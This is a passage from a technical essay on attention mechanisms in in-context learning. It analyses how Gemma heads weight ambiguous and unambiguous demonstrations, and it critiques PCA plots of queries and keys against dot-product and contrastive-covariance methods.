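$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,p_i, \qquad \hat H = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}$$

They give no formula for $C$, but this one closely reproduces their values from the plotted weights. Evenly spread attention gives $C = (n+1)/2$ and $\hat H = 1$. If all the attention were on one demonstration, $\hat H$ would be 0.

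If attention were spread evenly over ten demonstrations, its average position would be 5.5. In the uncontextualized run of gemma-2-2b, the averages for the five clear tasks were between 5.89 and 6.05, so recency bias shifted attention by only about half a demonstration. In the contextualized run, which used the intact model, the averages were between 5.39 and 5.91. Contextualization therefore removed most or all of the recency bias in four tasks. The exception was English to French, where the average moved only from 6.04 to 5.91 and the entropy from .990 to .991.

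This rebalancing depends on prompt length. With three demonstrations, contextualization moved the center of attention slightly later in four of the five tasks. Entropy in the clear tasks was at least .96 at every length in both runs, so on average no single demonstration dominated.

Wang and colleagues seem to have averaged the attention across heads before computing the entropy, because the entropy of the plotted averages for the past-tense task almost exactly matches the values in their table. A high entropy therefore describes the heads as a group, and individual heads may be much more selective. If one head put all its attention on the first demonstration and another put all of it on the second, the average would be split evenly between the two, although neither head spread its attention.

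### Ambiguous tasks

When some demonstrations are ambiguous, position no longer explains which ones get the most attention. In the Chinese task, gemma-2-2b's attention is .21 on the second demonstration and .23 on the fourth, but only .15 on the fifth, the most recent. Five of the six models clearly favor the two unambiguous demonstrations. Gemma-2-27b, the largest, barely favors them, with 43% of its attention on the two compared with 40% under an even split.

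These figures come from the uncontextualized run, so the keys of an unambiguous pair must already be distinctive when the model processes that pair alone. The distinguishing feature need not be informativeness itself, since a head that attended less to repeated characters would produce the same pattern.

The heads attend more to unambiguous demonstrations in the intact model. Wang and colleagues used past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, in which the third, sixth and ninth are unambiguous. In gemma-2-2b, these three received 32% of the heads' total attention in the uncontextualized run and 61% in the contextualized run.

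If attention on the demonstrations were spread evenly, three of the ten would get 30% of it, so 32% is close to no preference. But both percentages are shares of attention to the whole prompt, and the demonstrations together received 86% of that attention in the uncontextualized run and 95% in the contextualized one. As shares of the attention on demonstrations alone, the figures are about 37% and 64%. By either measure, most of the preference in this task appears only in the contextualized run.

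Contextualization raised the weights of the three unambiguous demonstrations by different amounts. In the uncontextualized run, the weights were .09, .10 and .13, increasing toward the end as expected from recency. In the contextualized run, they were .27, .18 and .16, so the first demonstration that revealed the rule got the most weight. Later demonstrations may add less once the rule is clear, and their contextualized keys could reflect that. But these averages come from one task in one arrangement, and they don't test that explanation.

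The entropies for gemma-2-2b show how far the pattern extends to the other ambiguous tasks. Each cell gives the value in the uncontextualized run and then in the contextualized run, averaged over the two arrangements of each task:

| Task | 3 demonstrations | 5 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | .971 → .848 | .980 → .893 | .983 → .881 |
| Chinese | .976 → .815 | .974 → .877 | .978 → .899 |
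| Japanese | .991 → .940 | .992 → .967 | .992 → .976 |
| French | .961 → .824 | .966 → .889 | .983 → .917 |
| Capitalization | .996 → .855 | .992 → .901 | .986 → .910 |

Entropy fell in every case, by an average of about .12 with three demonstrations and .07 with ten. Normalized entropy responds weakly to moderate concentration, so a small drop can reflect a large shift in attention. In the past-tense example, entropy fell by about .10 when the share of attention on the three unambiguous demonstrations rose from 37% to 64%. Even if those three received all the attention, split evenly, the entropy would still be .48.

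The shift was small in the Japanese task, where entropy with ten demonstrations fell only from .992 to .976. If attention was spread evenly among the three unambiguous demonstrations, and evenly among the seven others, an entropy of .976 would mean that the three received about 46% of it. There may be a real preference for them, but it is much smaller than in the past-tense task. Japanese is the only ambiguous task without repeated words, so repetition could partly explain the large shifts in the other four.

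Entropy also measures only how concentrated the attention is, not where it goes. A drop in entropy could equally come from attention moving to one ambiguous demonstration. Entropy alone can't rule this out, though the weights in the past-tense example do for that case.

### Adding up one-demonstration vectors

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a prompt's function vector can be divided into contributions from single demonstrations. They masked attention so that the final token could attend only to demonstration $i$ and the test input, and recorded the function vector $v_i$ under this restriction. Then they approximated the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

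$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(p)$$

The weights $w_i$ are the same for a whole batch of prompts. Wang and colleagues found them by minimizing the squared error over the batch, with a small penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{b=1}^{B}\Bigl\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(p_b) - v(p_b)\Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

With five demonstrations, the same five numbers have to fit every prompt in the batch, and each vector in gemma-2-2b has 2,304 entries. For prompts with three and five demonstrations, the mean cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. The mean $R^2$, the proportion of variation that the fit explains, was at least 0.875. When injected into prompts without demonstrations, the sums kept at least 97% of the real vectors' accuracy, according to the slides.

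Suppose a head puts weight $m_i$ on demonstration $i$, and $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the values in that demonstration. Ignoring the test input, the head's output is $\sum_i m_i u_i$. If the head could attend only to demonstration $i$, softmax would put all the weight on that demonstration, and the output would be $u_i$. For one head and one prompt, with unchanged queries and keys, the full output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of the outputs the head would produce from each demonstration alone.

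The real test differs in three ways that could have made the fit poor. A function vector sums the outputs of 20 heads in gemma-2-2b, which may divide their attention differently, but each demonstration gets only one weight $w_i$. Attention also varies from prompt to prompt, while the fitted weights do not. Finally, hiding demonstrations from the final token in lower layers changes the vector from which later queries are computed, which might redistribute the remaining attention. The good fit means that these effects are small or largely cancel.

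Each weight $w_i$ belongs to a position, and within each batch of ambiguous prompts the unambiguous demonstrations are always at the same positions. This makes the test easier, because a single weight can represent both position and informativeness. If the positions varied within a batch, one set of weights could not match the unambiguous demonstrations in every prompt.

Wang and colleagues compared the fit with two null tests. In one, they shuffled the entries of the one-demonstration vectors and flipped signs at random. This preserved the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but destroyed their alignment with the full vector. Cosine similarity fell to nearly zero, so the method cannot fit just any set of vectors.

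The other null test paired each full function vector with one-demonstration vectors from the wrong prompts. The cosine was still often about 0.80 to 0.85, and $R^2$ about 0.70 to 0.80, so much of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. The evidence that a vector is built from its own demonstrations is the increase from that $R^2$ to at least 0.875 with the right prompts. This increase is real but much smaller than one would expect from the headline figures.

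Wang and colleagues also tried 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models. Cosines ranged from .846 to .965 and $R^2$ from .694 to .899. The lowest values, for countries and capitals in the contextualized run of Gemma-2-9b, are no better than the wrong-prompt fits typically were for shorter prompts. A higher cosine also did not always mean a stronger effect. In that run, the fitted vector for the ambiguous past-tense task had a cosine of .910 but kept only 82% of the injection accuracy, while the one for capitals had a lower cosine and slightly outperformed the real vector. They call this check preliminary, and additivity is less certain in long prompts than in short ones.

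The fitted weights follow much the same pattern as attention. For countries and capitals with five demonstrations, they rose steadily from .16 to .31 in the uncontextualized run. In the contextualized run, the second demonstration had the largest weight, at .36. (The printed weights for parks and countries in the contextualized run are identical to those for English to French in the uncontextualized run, so at least one of the two rows must be an error.) In the ambiguous tasks, weight moved toward the second and fourth demonstrations, which were the unambiguous ones. For Japanese, their share of the total rose from 46% to 69%, a much clearer shift than the one in the entropy of attention.

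These weights, however, are regression coefficients, not attention shares. Attention can never be negative, but in the contextualized run the fifth demonstration had a weight of −.01 in the past-tense task and −.09 in the capitalization task. In that run, the vector for a late demonstration can include information from earlier ones. The vectors then overlap, and the regression can move weight from one to another with little loss of fit. The Japanese shift is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an equally large shift in attention would have been.

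### Attention without influence

In the "bar" heads that Yu and Ananiadou found in Llama-7B, the label tokens that received more attention could have less influence on the answer. When "foo" was the right answer, these heads attended almost twice as much to the "foo" tokens (0.37) as to the "bar" tokens (0.20). But the values at the "bar" tokens favored "bar" so strongly that, even after weighting by attention, those tokens contributed more to the choice between the labels than the "foo" tokens did.

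In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) compared many heads' attention to demonstrations with the demonstrations' influence on their outputs. In one task, models had to infer an arithmetic operation from demonstrations, one of which had an answer computed with a different operation. A single wrong demonstration among as many as eight lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across models and tasks. For each head, Jiao and colleagues measured the average attention per token to a demonstration and how much the head's output at the final token changed when they corrupted that demonstration. The two were only weakly correlated. They can differ because a head can attend to a part of a demonstration that the corruption leaves unchanged. A head's output can also change because the corruption altered the vectors of later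 demonstrations that the head attends to instead.

Even when a head's attention affects its output, later heads can cancel the effect. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that match sentences to labels favor recent demonstrations, but Gao and Gao found that reordering twelve demonstrations did not change the model's average preference for the right label. A separate group of 24 heads pushes against the most recent label. When Gao and Gao removed these heads, the model favored whichever label came last. Judging by the matching heads' attention alone, one would wrongly predict that the intact model favors recent labels on average. On half of the individual prompts, however, reordering changed the log-odds of the right label by more than 1, a factor of at least 2.7 in the odds.

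Attention averages also don't show why a head attends to "make: made". The cause could be the change of tense, the difference between input and output, or some other property that the unambiguous pairs share. The query may also affect the attention, since it can depend on the demonstrations even in the uncontextualized run. An attention weight combines the query and key into a single number, so Wang and colleagues examine the two vectors by plotting them together and by swapping keys between demonstrations.

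## Plotting queries and keys from many prompts together

Researchers collect query and key vectors from many prompts and plot them together to see whether the keys of informative pairs such as "make: made" resemble each other across prompts, and whether a change in attention came from the query or from the keys. Attention weights cannot show either. A two-dimensional plot of vectors with 256 entries loses most of the detail, so its usefulness depends on which details it keeps.

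### The plot for one head

Wang and colleagues made such a plot for the top-ranked function-vector head of gemma-2-2b, presumably the one with the highest average indirect effect. For each prompt, they recorded the head's query at the final token. Within each demonstration, they recorded only the key of the token that got the most attention from that query. They did this in both the uncontextualized and the contextualized run. For each category of vector, they drew a random sample from 100 prompts. Then they fitted a single principal component analysis to the queries and keys together.

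Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two directions preserves at least as much of their variation as projecting them onto any other plane.

In symbols, let $z$ be any query or key in the pool, $\mu$ the mean of the whole pool, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the first two directions, each of length 1. The vector appears in the plot at

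$$\bigl(u_1 \cdot (z-\mu),\; u_2 \cdot (z-\mu)\bigr)$$

The shared projection uses the same mean and directions for queries and keys. With two separate analyses, their positions would not be comparable.

For the ambiguous tasks, the keys of ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations largely overlap in the uncontextualized run. In the contextualized run, the unambiguous keys form their own cluster, which is noticeably closer to the queries along the first component.

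Attention weights already showed that the heads in the intact model shift attention toward unambiguous demonstrations. The plot also shows that the keys of unambiguous demonstrations separate from those of ambiguous ones. A change in the query alone could have shifted the attention too, but it would not have moved the keys.

The mask makes the first demonstration's keys the same in both runs, so any movement of the keys must come from the second and later demonstrations.

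PCA also receives no labels, so the types that Wang and colleagues used to color the points did not affect the directions it chose. A method that did use the types could separate the points under almost any labeling, because a flat boundary can nearly always divide 200 points in a space of 256 dimensions. The two kinds of key differ along PCA's first component, so their difference is part of the largest variation in the pool, which was not guaranteed.

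For the clear tasks, which have no such types to color, Wang and colleagues labeled each key by whether its token lies in the front or back half of the "example token sequence". This phrase most naturally means the tokens of one demonstration, so in "swim: swam" the front half would be the input and the back half the output. But they say the label reflects positional bias, so the phrase could also mean the whole list of demonstrations. They describe no separation for these tasks.

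### Distance is not the dot product

It is natural to read nearness in such a plot as attention, so that the closer a key lies to the queries, the more attention it should get. But a head computes dot products, which are related to distance by

$$\lVert q-k \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot k$$

For a given query, the first term on the right is the same for every key. If all keys had the same length, the second term would also be the same, and the nearest key would always have the largest dot product. When keys differ in length, a long key can lie far from the query and still have the largest dot product with it.

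For example, a head whose vectors have only two entries might have the query (2, 0) and two keys, A at (1, 0) and B at (3, 3). A is at distance 1 from the query and B is at distance 3.2, so a reader of the plot would pick A. But the dot product with the query is 2 for A and 6 for B, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ and applying softmax gives B 94% of the attention. Comparing angles would also favor A, since it points in the same direction as the query and B is 45 degrees off.

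Distance has a further problem, because the same attention weights are compatible with many different plots. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, described two changes to the vectors that leave attention as it was. One is to add the same vector $v$ to every key. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, which makes no difference here, the weight on key $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{q \cdot (k_j + v)}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot (k_l + v)}} = \frac{e^{q \cdot v}\, e^{q \cdot k_j}}{e^{q \cdot v} \sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l}} = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l}}$$

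The added vector raises or lowers every logit by the same amount, $q \cdot v$, which cancels. The other change is to multiply all queries by a number $c$ and divide all keys by it:

$$(c\,q) \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{c}\,k\right) = q \cdot k$$

Here even the dot products stay the same. In the toy head, either change is enough to reverse which key is nearer:

| Version | Query | Key A | Key B | Distance to A | Distance to B | Dot products | Attention on B |
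|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2 and 6 | 94% |
| (−2, −3) added to both keys | (2, 0) | (−1, −3) | (1, 0) | 4.2 | 1.0 | −2 and 2 | 94% |
| Query doubled, keys halved | (4, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2 and 6 | 94% |

The head's attention weights are the same in all three versions, so they don't determine where the cloud of keys lies relative to the cloud of queries, or how large the two clouds are.

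Adding the same vector to every key preserves the gap between ambiguous and unambiguous keys, but it can change which group lies nearer the queries. Wang and colleagues' finding that the two groups separate is therefore more robust than their finding about which group is nearer. The latter depends on where the keys sit relative to the queries, which attention does not determine. Wang and colleagues don't mention adjusting the placement or scale before the PCA.

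For gemma-2-2b, the first of these invariances is only approximate, because the model caps its logits at 50. If two keys have logits of 2 and 1, the cap barely changes the difference, and the first key gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the second. If adding a vector raised both logits by 30, the cap would turn 32 and 31 into about 28.2 and 27.6. The difference would shrink to about 0.69, and the first key would get only about twice as much attention. This first invariance holds well as long as the logits stay small compared with 50. The scaling invariance is exact even with the cap, because scaling does not change the logits.

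### Adjusting the plot so that distance tracks attention

Yeh and colleagues used this freedom to make their plots easier to read. They built an interactive tool that shows the queries and keys of every attention head in a model. It covers the language models BERT and GPT-2 and two versions of the image model ViT, each of which has 144 heads. For the language models, they sampled 200 sentences per dataset, which gave about 10,000 points per head.

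Before projecting the vectors, they shifted each head's keys so that the average key matched the average query. Then they chose the scale $c$ that made distance and dot product agree best, giving extra weight to pairs that were close together. Both steps leave attention unchanged, and together they removed much of the empty space between the queries and the keys.

To check how well this worked, Yeh and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between distance and dot product in each head. They measured distance by angle (cosine distance) because ordinary distance generally gave weaker results. A correlation of −1 would mean that closer pairs always had larger dot products. On sentences from Wikipedia, the correlation averaged −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. On photographs, it averaged −0.873 and −0.884 for the two versions of ViT.

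These are strong correlations, but they leave room for many errors. If distance and dot product followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of −0.938 would mean that, of two randomly chosen query-key pairs, the one with the smaller distance had the larger dot product about 89% of the time. For −0.792, it would be about 80%. The weaker correlation is for GPT-2, which is the closer of the two models in design to Gemma and Llama because its tokens can attend only to earlier text.

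Yeh and colleagues seem to have measured these distances on the full vectors, so projecting the vectors onto a flat plot introduces additional error. They had also tuned the scale to make distance agree with dot product, so the correlations don't apply to a plot without such tuning, or to a model from 2024. The correlations are best read as evidence that distance could serve as a rough guide to attention in the models of that time, after the right preparation.

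Scaling and shifting the vectors mattered most in GPT-2. Before scaling, its queries were on average 4.59 units shorter than its keys, while in BERT they were 0.41 units longer. In some early layers of GPT-2, the queries and keys remained separate even after the shift. None of the experts Yeh and colleagues interviewed could explain the difference in length.

The shape of a plot sometimes indicated what a head attended to. In several heads in layer 3 of BERT, the points formed spirals ordered by position in the sentence, and each token mostly attended to the next one. In heads whose queries and keys overlapped heavily, tokens tended to attend to themselves or to other copies of the same word. The plots suggested these patterns, and Yeh and colleagues confirmed them by looking at attention weights in single sentences.

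One of the experts still asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The expert was worried about t-SNE and UMAP, two projection methods that are designed to keep neighboring points together but can distort the overall arrangement. PCA does not bend the space this way, but it discards whole directions.

### What PCA can leave out

PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, while attention depends on how the keys vary along the direction of the query. These need not be the same. Consider another toy head with four keys and four identical queries:

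- two unambiguous keys at (10, 1) and (−10, 1)
- two ambiguous keys at (10, −1) and (−10, −1)
- four queries, all at (0, 2)

The keys' first entry might encode something like word length. It varies a lot, but the queries' first entry is 0, so only the second entry affects the dot products. These are 2 for the unambiguous keys and −2 for the ambiguous ones. After dividing by $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{2}$ and applying the softmax, the unambiguous pair gets 94% of the attention.

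The first principal component is the first entry, which accounts for 97% of the variation in the pool. A plot of that component alone would place each unambiguous key exactly on top of an ambiguous one, hiding the difference that determines the attention. A plot of two components can also hide this difference when it lies along the third component or a later one.

Conversely, keys can be far apart on the plot and still receive equal attention. If the unambiguous keys were at (10, 0) and the ambiguous ones at (−10, 0), they would form two distant clusters, but their dot products with the query (0, 2) would all be 0, so attention would be even. Clusters show that the keys differ, but whether that difference affects a head's attention depends on its queries.

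Heads in gemma-2-2b share keys in pairs, so the head plotted by Wang and colleagues has a partner whose keys are equally well separated. The partner may still attend to something entirely different.

The plot itself shows a sign of the first kind of error. In the uncontextualized run, the two kinds of key look mixed, but the function-vector heads already attend more to unambiguous demonstrations. In the attention weights that Wang and colleagues show for ten past-tense demonstrations, each unambiguous demonstration gets on average about 1.4 times as much attention as each ambiguous one without contextualization, and about 4 times as much with it.

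A rough calculation shows why a preference of 1.4 to 1 could be invisible in a plot. Assume that a query has length $\sqrt{d} = 16$, that keys in each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that each demonstration has one relevant token. The unambiguous keys must then lie $s$ farther along the query's direction to lead by $s$ in the attention logit. A preference of 1.4 to 1 requires a lead of about 0.3, and a preference of about 4 to 1 requires a lead of about 1.4. Bell curves that far apart overlap by about 87% and 48%, so a plot would show a single cluster in the first case, even along the best possible direction.

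Real queries and keys don't have such tidy distributions, and the weights are averages over 20 heads while the plot shows one. But the calculation shows how the keys can look mixed in a run where the heads already give more weight to one kind of demonstration. The keys of unambiguous demonstrations may therefore have an advantage before contextualization, even though the keys overlap in the plot.

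Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they fitted one PCA to both runs or a separate one to each. With separate fits, the first component could be a different direction in each plot. Keys that overlap in the uncontextualized plot might then be separated along a direction that PCA ranked lower in that run.

Nearness along a single component needs care for another reason. The first component changes the difference between the dot products of two keys, $k_a$ and $k_b$, by

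$$(q \cdot u_1)\,\bigl((k_a - k_b) \cdot u_1\bigr)$$

The sign depends on which side of the zero vector the query lies. But PCA subtracts the mean of the pool, so the center of the plot is the average point and the zero vector could be anywhere. Suppose that before centering, the queries had a coordinate of −1 on the first component, the unambiguous keys −3 and the ambiguous keys −5. The unambiguous keys would be nearer the queries, but this component would add only 3 to their dot products with the queries, compared with 5 for the ambiguous keys.

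This reversal probably doesn't fully explain the actual plot, because attention does move toward unambiguous demonstrations in the intact model. The attention weights support the natural reading of the plot, but the plot is not independent evidence about attention. To find the directions that matter for matching, some researchers compare activations from prompts that differ in one respect instead of relying on total variation.

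### Before or after rotation

Wang and colleagues do not say whether they took the vectors before or after the rotary position encoding, and their paper does not link to code that would show which.

After rotation, where queries and keys appear in the plot also depends on their positions in the prompt. In the pair of entries that rotates fastest, identical keys at seven consecutive positions would be spread around almost a full circle. Queries that were identical before rotation would also appear in different places, because the final token's position depends on the prompt's length.

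Before rotation, these effects disappear, but the first invariance no longer holds. If one adds $v$ to every key before the rotation, then for a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ the dot product changes, in each pair of entries, by

$$q^\top R\bigl((n-m)\theta\bigr)\, v$$

This depends on the key's position, so it no longer cancels in the softmax. Shifting the keys as Yeh and colleagues did would therefore preserve attention only for vectors recorded after rotation. They did not have to choose between recording before and after rotation, because BERT, GPT-2 and ViT add position information to the token vectors before any head computes a query or a key. The scaling invariance holds whether the vectors are recorded before or after rotation.

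Plotting the vectors before or after rotation may make little difference for this head. Each vector has 128 pairs of entries, and with the standard setting about half of the pairs turn by less than half a radian over 50 tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that the largest entries of queries and keys in Gemma 7B are in the pairs that turn slowly. If this is also true of this head, the plot would look similar before and after rotation. If the head relied on pairs that turn quickly, some of the spread in the clusters could come from position alone.

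### Which keys are in the plot

Each key in the plot is the one in its demonstration that best matches the query, so the plot makes keys look better aligned with queries than they typically are. Keys are selected this way for both ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations, so the selection does not automatically create a difference between the two kinds of demonstration.

Choosing the most attended token could still contribute to the clusters. That token might usually be the output word in an unambiguous demonstration but a separator in an ambiguous one. Keys of words and separators probably differ a good deal, so the clusters would then partly reflect the type of token. The chosen token can also change between the two runs, since the query and the keys both change. Always using the last token of the output would rule this out, but it would include some keys that the head barely attends to.

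Length also matters, because the maximum over more tokens is higher on average even when the tokens are no better suited to the query. In the Japanese task, for example, "玉ねぎ" may take more tokens than "大学". The attention weights that Wang and colleagues report for whole demonstrations are sums over tokens, so they also tend to be higher for longer demonstrations, other things being equal.

The plot compares keys from ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations, all of which are correct examples of the task. It contains no keys from filler words, unrelated sentences or demonstrations with wrong answers, so it doesn't show how well a head ignores irrelevant text. A head might separate ambiguous from unambiguous demonstrations well but be poor at ignoring an irrelevant paragraph, or the reverse.

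Pooling many prompts can also make ambiguous and unambiguous keys overlap even when the head prefers the unambiguous key in every prompt, because softmax only compares keys within a prompt. Suppose the unambiguous key has a logit of 10 and the ambiguous key 8 in one prompt, while in another prompt they have 5 and 3. The margin is the same in both, so the head gives the unambiguous key about 7.4 times as much attention each time. But in the pool, the first prompt's ambiguous key scores higher than the second prompt's unambiguous key.

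By the same algebra, adding one vector to every key in a prompt leaves the attention weights unchanged, and this vector can differ between prompts. Such shifts can spread the pooled keys out or draw them together. Subtracting each prompt's average key before pooling would remove this source of variation (again, for vectors recorded after rotation) and better test whether the keys within a prompt differ in a consistent direction.

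Wang and colleagues present the plot as an intuitive visualization and do not measure the separation. One useful measure would be the share of keys that a boundary fitted on other prompts classifies correctly. The test needs separate prompts because such a boundary can easily fit its own sample by chance.

The plot also covers only one head of one small model. Gemma-2-27b would be an interesting comparison because its heads barely favor the unambiguous demonstrations in the uncontextualized run on the Chinese task. If its keys separated as clearly as those of gemma-2-2b, separation in a plot would predict attention poorly. Testing whether the keys cause the preference requires experiments that swap them between demonstrations.

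### Averaging the dot products instead

A more direct approach is to compare the dot products themselves, without plotting the queries and keys. *SANVis*, a visualization system by Park, Na and colleagues (2019), did this before the joint plots of *AttentionViz*. For one head of a model that translates English into French, it grouped similar queries from a whole set of sentences into clusters, typically 16 of them, and separately did the same for the keys. It then computed the dot product between the center of each query cluster and the center of each key cluster.

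In one head, a query cluster of mostly auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "are" had a high dot product with a key cluster of mostly nouns, including "world" and "life". Park and colleagues concluded that the head connects such verbs with nouns. They compared the clusters by dot product, as attention does, so the result did not depend on how far apart the clusters would be in a plot.

Comparing centers is equivalent to averaging over all individual pairs. If $\bar q$ is the mean of $N$ queries and $\bar k$ the mean of $M$ keys, then

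$$\bar q \cdot \bar k = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} q_i \cdot k_j$$

For the question of informative demonstrations, the useful quantity is the difference between two such averages, one for unambiguous keys and one for ambiguous keys:

$$\Delta = \bar q \cdot \left(\bar k_{\text{unamb}} - \bar k_{\text{amb}}\right)$$

Neither adding the same vector to all keys nor scaling changes $\Delta$, because the added vector cancels in the subtraction and $c$ cancels with $1/c$. Unlike a projection, $\Delta$ also keeps everything that affects the average dot product. In gemma-2-2b, dividing $\Delta$ by $\sqrt{d} = 16$ gives a difference in logits, so a $\Delta$ of 16 would correspond to about 2.7 times the attention if the cap had little effect.

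Wang and colleagues computed average dot products of this kind for the top head of gemma-2-2b, using 100 trials for each of the five ambiguous tasks. The keys came from randomly chosen ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations in both the uncontextualized and the contextualized run. The queries came from prompts whose demonstrations followed the original task or altered versions of it. They chart these averages next to the injection accuracies, but in the text they discuss attention shares and accuracy and quote none of the averages.

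Such averages can also mislead, because softmax is not linear. Suppose each prompt has one unambiguous and one ambiguous key, and the unambiguous key's logit is 4 higher in half of the prompts and 2 lower in the other half. Its average lead is 1. A lead of 1 in every prompt would give it 73% of the attention, but it actually gets 98% in one half of the prompts and 12% in the other, or 55% on average. Detecting this requires knowing how much the within-prompt differences vary across prompts, as well as their mean.

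## Finding the directions in which queries and keys match

An average difference in dot products shows that a head's queries match one kind of key better than another, but not which directions in the vectors produce the difference. PCA ranks directions by variation, not by their effect on attention, so it doesn't identify them either. Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 search for the directions that change the dot product.

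### Subtracting mismatched pairs from matched pairs

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that the researcher chooses, such as the category of a word. They compare each query $q$ with two keys. The key $k^+$ matches the query on that feature and the key $k^-$ does not, while the keys' other features stay the same or vary at random. For each pair they compute the outer product $qk^\top$, a square table of every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key. They average the tables for matched and for mismatched pairs, and subtract:

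$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,k^{+\top}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,k^{-\top}\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top\bigr]$$

They call $\Delta C$ a contrastive covariance, using the word loosely, since they do not subtract the means first. Anything that $k^+$ and $k^-$ share cancels. A singular value decomposition then splits the table into pairs of directions:

$$\Delta C = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

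Each $u_i$ is a direction in query space, and $v_i$ is its partner in key space. The nonnegative singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the match links the two. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank, the number of dimensions it occupies, by counting how many singular values are needed for their squares to reach 99% of the total sum of squares.

The toy head whose first principal component did not show the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous keys is a good test of the decomposition. Its unambiguous keys average (0, 1), its ambiguous keys average (0, −1), and every query is (0, 2), so the only nonzero entry of $\Delta C$ is a 4 in the second row and second column. The decomposition gives a single pair of directions, both along the second entry, even though the first entry accounts for 97% of the variation.

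A large singular value does not guarantee that a direction affects attention. The average lead of the matching key in the dot product is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\cdot(k^+-k^-)\bigr] = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot v_i)$$

If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are at right angles, queries and keys both encode the feature, but the head does not use it to compare them. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ point in opposite directions, a match on the feature lowers attention. So the directions still need a causal test, which Lee and colleagues carry out.

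### A task with known answers

They first tried the method on a single attention head trained on an artificial task. The head receives 16 vectors, each carrying a label and two hidden features, $z_1$ and $z_2$. It also receives a selector vector with the same features as one of the 16, and it must attend to that vector and return its label. Random matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ write the features into the 16 vectors, and different ones, $B_1$ and $B_2$, write them into the selector, so the head has to learn how the two encodings correspond.

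Suppose the matching key has the selector's value of $z_1$, the other key has a different value $z_1'$, and both have the same randomly drawn value of $z_2$. Leaving out noise and labels, the difference between the keys is $W_K A_1(z_1 - z_1')$, so

$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[z_1 (z_1 - z_1')^\top\bigr]\;A_1^\top W_K^\top$$

The second feature drops out because it is independent of the first and averages zero. What remains has the rank of $z_1$.

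Lee and colleagues trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions and varied the number of dimensions in each feature. The method recovered the ranks of both features as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. In one head with 16 dimensions, $z_1$ consisted of three numbers that were each 1 or −1, so its eight possible values were the corners of a cube. When Lee and colleagues projected the queries and keys onto the recovered directions, the cube appeared, and queries and keys with the same value of $z_1$ fell on the same corner.

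They then exchanged the coordinates of two keys, $k_a$ and $k_b$, within the recovered key directions $V$ and left the rest of each key alone:

$$\tilde k_a = k_a + VV^\top(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + VV^\top(k_a - k_b)$$

Doing this for both features moved all the attention from the original vector to the new one. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when the features nearly filled the head, because a random swap then also replaces almost the whole key.

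When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This caused the method to estimate the ranks incorrectly, and part of $z_1$ in the query interacted with part of $z_2$ in the key. Lee and colleagues suggest that such interference has little effect after softmax because the largest logit still gets most of the attention. They leave open how often superposition occurs in the query-key spaces of real models, where the number of features a head must represent is unknown.

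Heads with enough dimensions, however, often handled each coordinate of a feature separately, so a feature the researchers had defined as three-dimensional acted as three one-dimensional features. The method finds the subspace for the feature it is given, but the model may not use that feature as a single unit.

### Categories, order and words in Llama

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran similar tests on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They began with "filter heads", which pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They took the query at the last token and the keys of the listed items from 2,000 prompts, and computed one contrastive covariance for each of five categories: fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries.

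$\Delta C$ had rank 1 for every category. This is less surprising if the queries used for the fruit matrix are all for fruit, as the definition suggests. When the queries are nearly the same, $\Delta C$ is close to the outer product of the average query and the average difference between the keys, which has rank 1.

The five directions span a small subspace. Swapping the keys' coordinates in that subspace moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, far more effectively than swapping their coordinates in a random five-dimensional subspace. But some attention did not move, so these heads also match on something the five directions don't capture.

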